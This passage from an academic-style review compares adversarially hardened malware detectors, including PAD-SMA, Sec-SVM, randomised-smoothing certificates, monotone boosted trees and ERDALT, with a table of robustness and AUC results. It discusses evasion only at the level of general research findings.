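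PAD-SMA's earlier evaluation reported an accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes, equivalent to an attack success rate below 16.55%. That result did not hold in the new test, where even PGD-ℓ₂, an older attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tried, succeeded 79.90% of the time. The test still supported the more modest claim that adversarial training makes an attacker change more features. PAD-SMA remained the hardest detector to evade, although it was only slightly better than AT-MaxMA under large changes, took much more computing and made more mistakes on benign apps.

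All eight detectors were neural networks, so the results can't show how a hardened classical detector would have done. But hardened linear models have also done poorly against new attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) reports that, before the attack, the ordinary Drebin detector caught 5,330 of 5,952 malware apps (90%), while Sec-SVM, a version hardened by spreading its weights evenly, caught 4,108 (69%). Sec-SVM therefore missed more ordinary malware, and it still didn't stop the attack.

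An attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the ordinary detector, but the two sets of altered apps had similar general statistics.

### What a certificate covers

Since each new attack can overturn the last result, some researchers try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. Randomised smoothing is one way to do this for networks that read raw bytes. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes at random from each, classifies what is left and takes a majority vote. In 2023, Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues applied it to Windows malware in a method later named RS-Del.

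The guarantee depends on the chance that random deletion removes every byte the attacker inserted. Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability *p*, and a share *q* of the votes on the original malware is "malicious". If an attacker inserts *r* bytes, the deletion removes all of them with probability *p*^*r*, and what remains is something the original file could have produced. The altered file therefore gets a share of at least *p*^*r* × *q* malicious votes. As long as this is more than half, the label can't change, whatever bytes the attacker inserts and wherever they go.

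For example, if *p* is 0.995 and *q* is 0.98, the guarantee holds for up to 134 inserted bytes, since 0.995^134 × 0.98 is just over 0.5. A similar calculation gives 130 for overwritten bytes. The detector has to estimate *q* from a finite number of votes, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

A certificate for 130 bytes would cover the attack on the 64-byte MS-DOS header but not the 10,000 bytes that Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended. To guarantee a result against that many bytes, even with unanimous votes, the detector could keep only about one byte in 14,400. An average file in their sample would be reduced to about 24 bytes, far too few to recognise malware.

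DRSM, a method from 2024, cuts a file into windows, has the network classify each one separately, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker overwrites one continuous stretch no longer than a window, the change can touch at most two windows. Each changed vote reduces the winning class's lead by two, so the attacker can't change the result if that lead is more than four votes. This guarantee depends on the changes being in one place, because an attacker who edits bytes throughout the file could affect every window.

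Neither proof depends on the classifier being a neural network. A simple n-gram model could vote on shortened files or separate windows in the same way. Smoothing is harder to combine with EMBER features, because random deletions destroy the file structure that many of those features come from. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* describes the loss as significant for the method by Huang and colleagues.

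### Monotone trees and features that can fall

A monotone detector guarantees that an attacker cannot evade it just by adding features, no matter how many. In 2018, Inigo Incer and colleagues built one for Windows malware from boosted trees. Pierazzi and colleagues report that its detection rate was 13% lower on average, that it raised many false alarms, and that people had to spend considerable time choosing features that are hard for an attacker to change. The guarantee also lowered the F1 of the monotone detectors that Herzog and colleagues built in 2026.

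Pierazzi and colleagues also object that, although their own attack adds benign code to malware, an attacker could instead start with a benign app and add only the malicious code needed. A monotone detector guarantees only that the modified app scores at least as high as the original, and the original's score may be well below the detection threshold.

The guarantee also depends on the features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines a detector as robust if no permitted change to a program can change its label from malicious to benign. A monotone model meets this definition if the attacker can only raise the features it uses. But an attacker can lower many EMBER features because they are proportions. If a suspicious byte value makes up 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes, its share is 10%. Appending 1,000 bytes with other values halves the share to 5%, and a monotone model may then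 lower its score.

In the paper's experiments, which used eight black-box attacks, the robustness of monotone boosted trees depended heavily on the features. On EMBER features, they resisted all eight attacks for only 73.5% of the malware, slightly less than ordinary boosted trees (75.0%). On the researchers' 40 hand-picked features, whose values attackers can hardly reduce, the monotone trees were never evaded. But their AUC, which measures how well the scores separate malicious from benign files, was 76.2%. Ordinary boosted trees on the same 40 features had an AUC of 92.3% and resisted the attacks for 99.0% of the malware, so the monotone constraint raised resistance by one percentage point and lowered AUC by about 16.

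The paper also proves that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. But the transformation in the proof ranks inputs by the score that the robust detector already gives them, so it doesn't help anyone find a robust detector.

ERDALT, the paper's own method, is a neural network designed to learn a useful transformation from examples of attacks. The first of its two parts combines the original features linearly, and the second is monotone.

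Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1. This swap could fool a monotone model that uses the separate counts, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT's training pushes the first part towards combinations like this sum, which never fall under any of the changes in its examples. Because the first part is linear, the effects of several changes add up, so a series of known changes can't lower the combined features either.

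ERDALT can't be evaded if training fully succeeds and includes every change an attacker can make. The proof assumes that a given edit always changes the features by one of a finite set of amounts. This assumption holds for counts, but the effect of appended bytes on a proportion depends on the file's size. The researchers therefore claim only empirical robustness for ERDALT.

Both parts are necessary. An ordinary network resisted the attacks for 82.0% of the malware. Adding only the linear part raised this to 91.0%, and adding only the monotone constraint lowered it to 71.5%. With both, the figure was 96.0%.

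### A hardened network against hardened trees

The same experiments include the most direct comparison of a hardened network with hardened tree ensembles. The researchers trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and tested on malware from 550 other families. Every defence could learn from 1,033 attacked samples. For each detector, they then took 200 malware files it had caught and ran each of the eight attacks on every file for up to a minute. In the next table, robustness is the share of files for which all eight attacks failed. Feature selection means keeping only the features whose values never fell in the example attacks.

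| Detector on EMBER features | Hardening | AUC, % | Robustness, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | none | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Random forest | none | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| Boosted trees | none | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Neural network | ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Random forest | adversarial training | 97.6 | about 95 |
| Boosted trees | adversarial training | 97.6 | about 95 |
| Neural network | ERDALT and adversarial training | 85.5 | 100 |
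| Random forest | feature selection | 95.2 | 100 |
| Boosted trees | feature selection | 93.8 | 100 |

Before hardening, the network was marginally more robust than the random forest, but hardening removed this advantage. At about 95% robustness, the tree ensembles had an AUC more than four points above ERDALT's. Among the detectors that no attack evaded, the random forest's AUC was almost ten points above the network's. Adversarial training didn't lower the AUC of either tree ensemble, so the drop in performance that Bostani and colleagues found for a linear model and a single tree doesn't apply to all classical detectors.

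These results are good evidence that tree ensembles can benefit from hardening too, but weak evidence that they are harder to evade than networks. All the attacks were black-box and had little time. The defences were trained on attacks much like those in the test, and an attacker with a new kind of edit might do far better. Even the perfect scores leave some doubt, because a test on 200 files would miss an attack that succeeds with 1.5% of all malware about one time in twenty. AUC also averages over all false-positive rates, whereas a real product has to work at a very low one.

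The table also lacks an ordinary network with full min-max adversarial training, the defence that the argument from gradient descent supports. Bostani and colleagues compared that defence only with a linear model and a single tree. Herzog and colleagues retrained both networks and tree ensembles on attacked apps, which helped the neural detector DRMD most, but their retraining was much cruder than min-max training.

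In these studies, hardened networks beat some hardened classical detectors and lost to others. None of the studies compares a network given full adversarial training with a tree ensemble hardened by robust splits or adversarial boosting, using the same malware features, the same false-positive rate and the strongest attack for each model. Because networks are easy to train by gradient descent, there is reason to expect them to have an advantage after hardening, but it would take such a comparison to show it.
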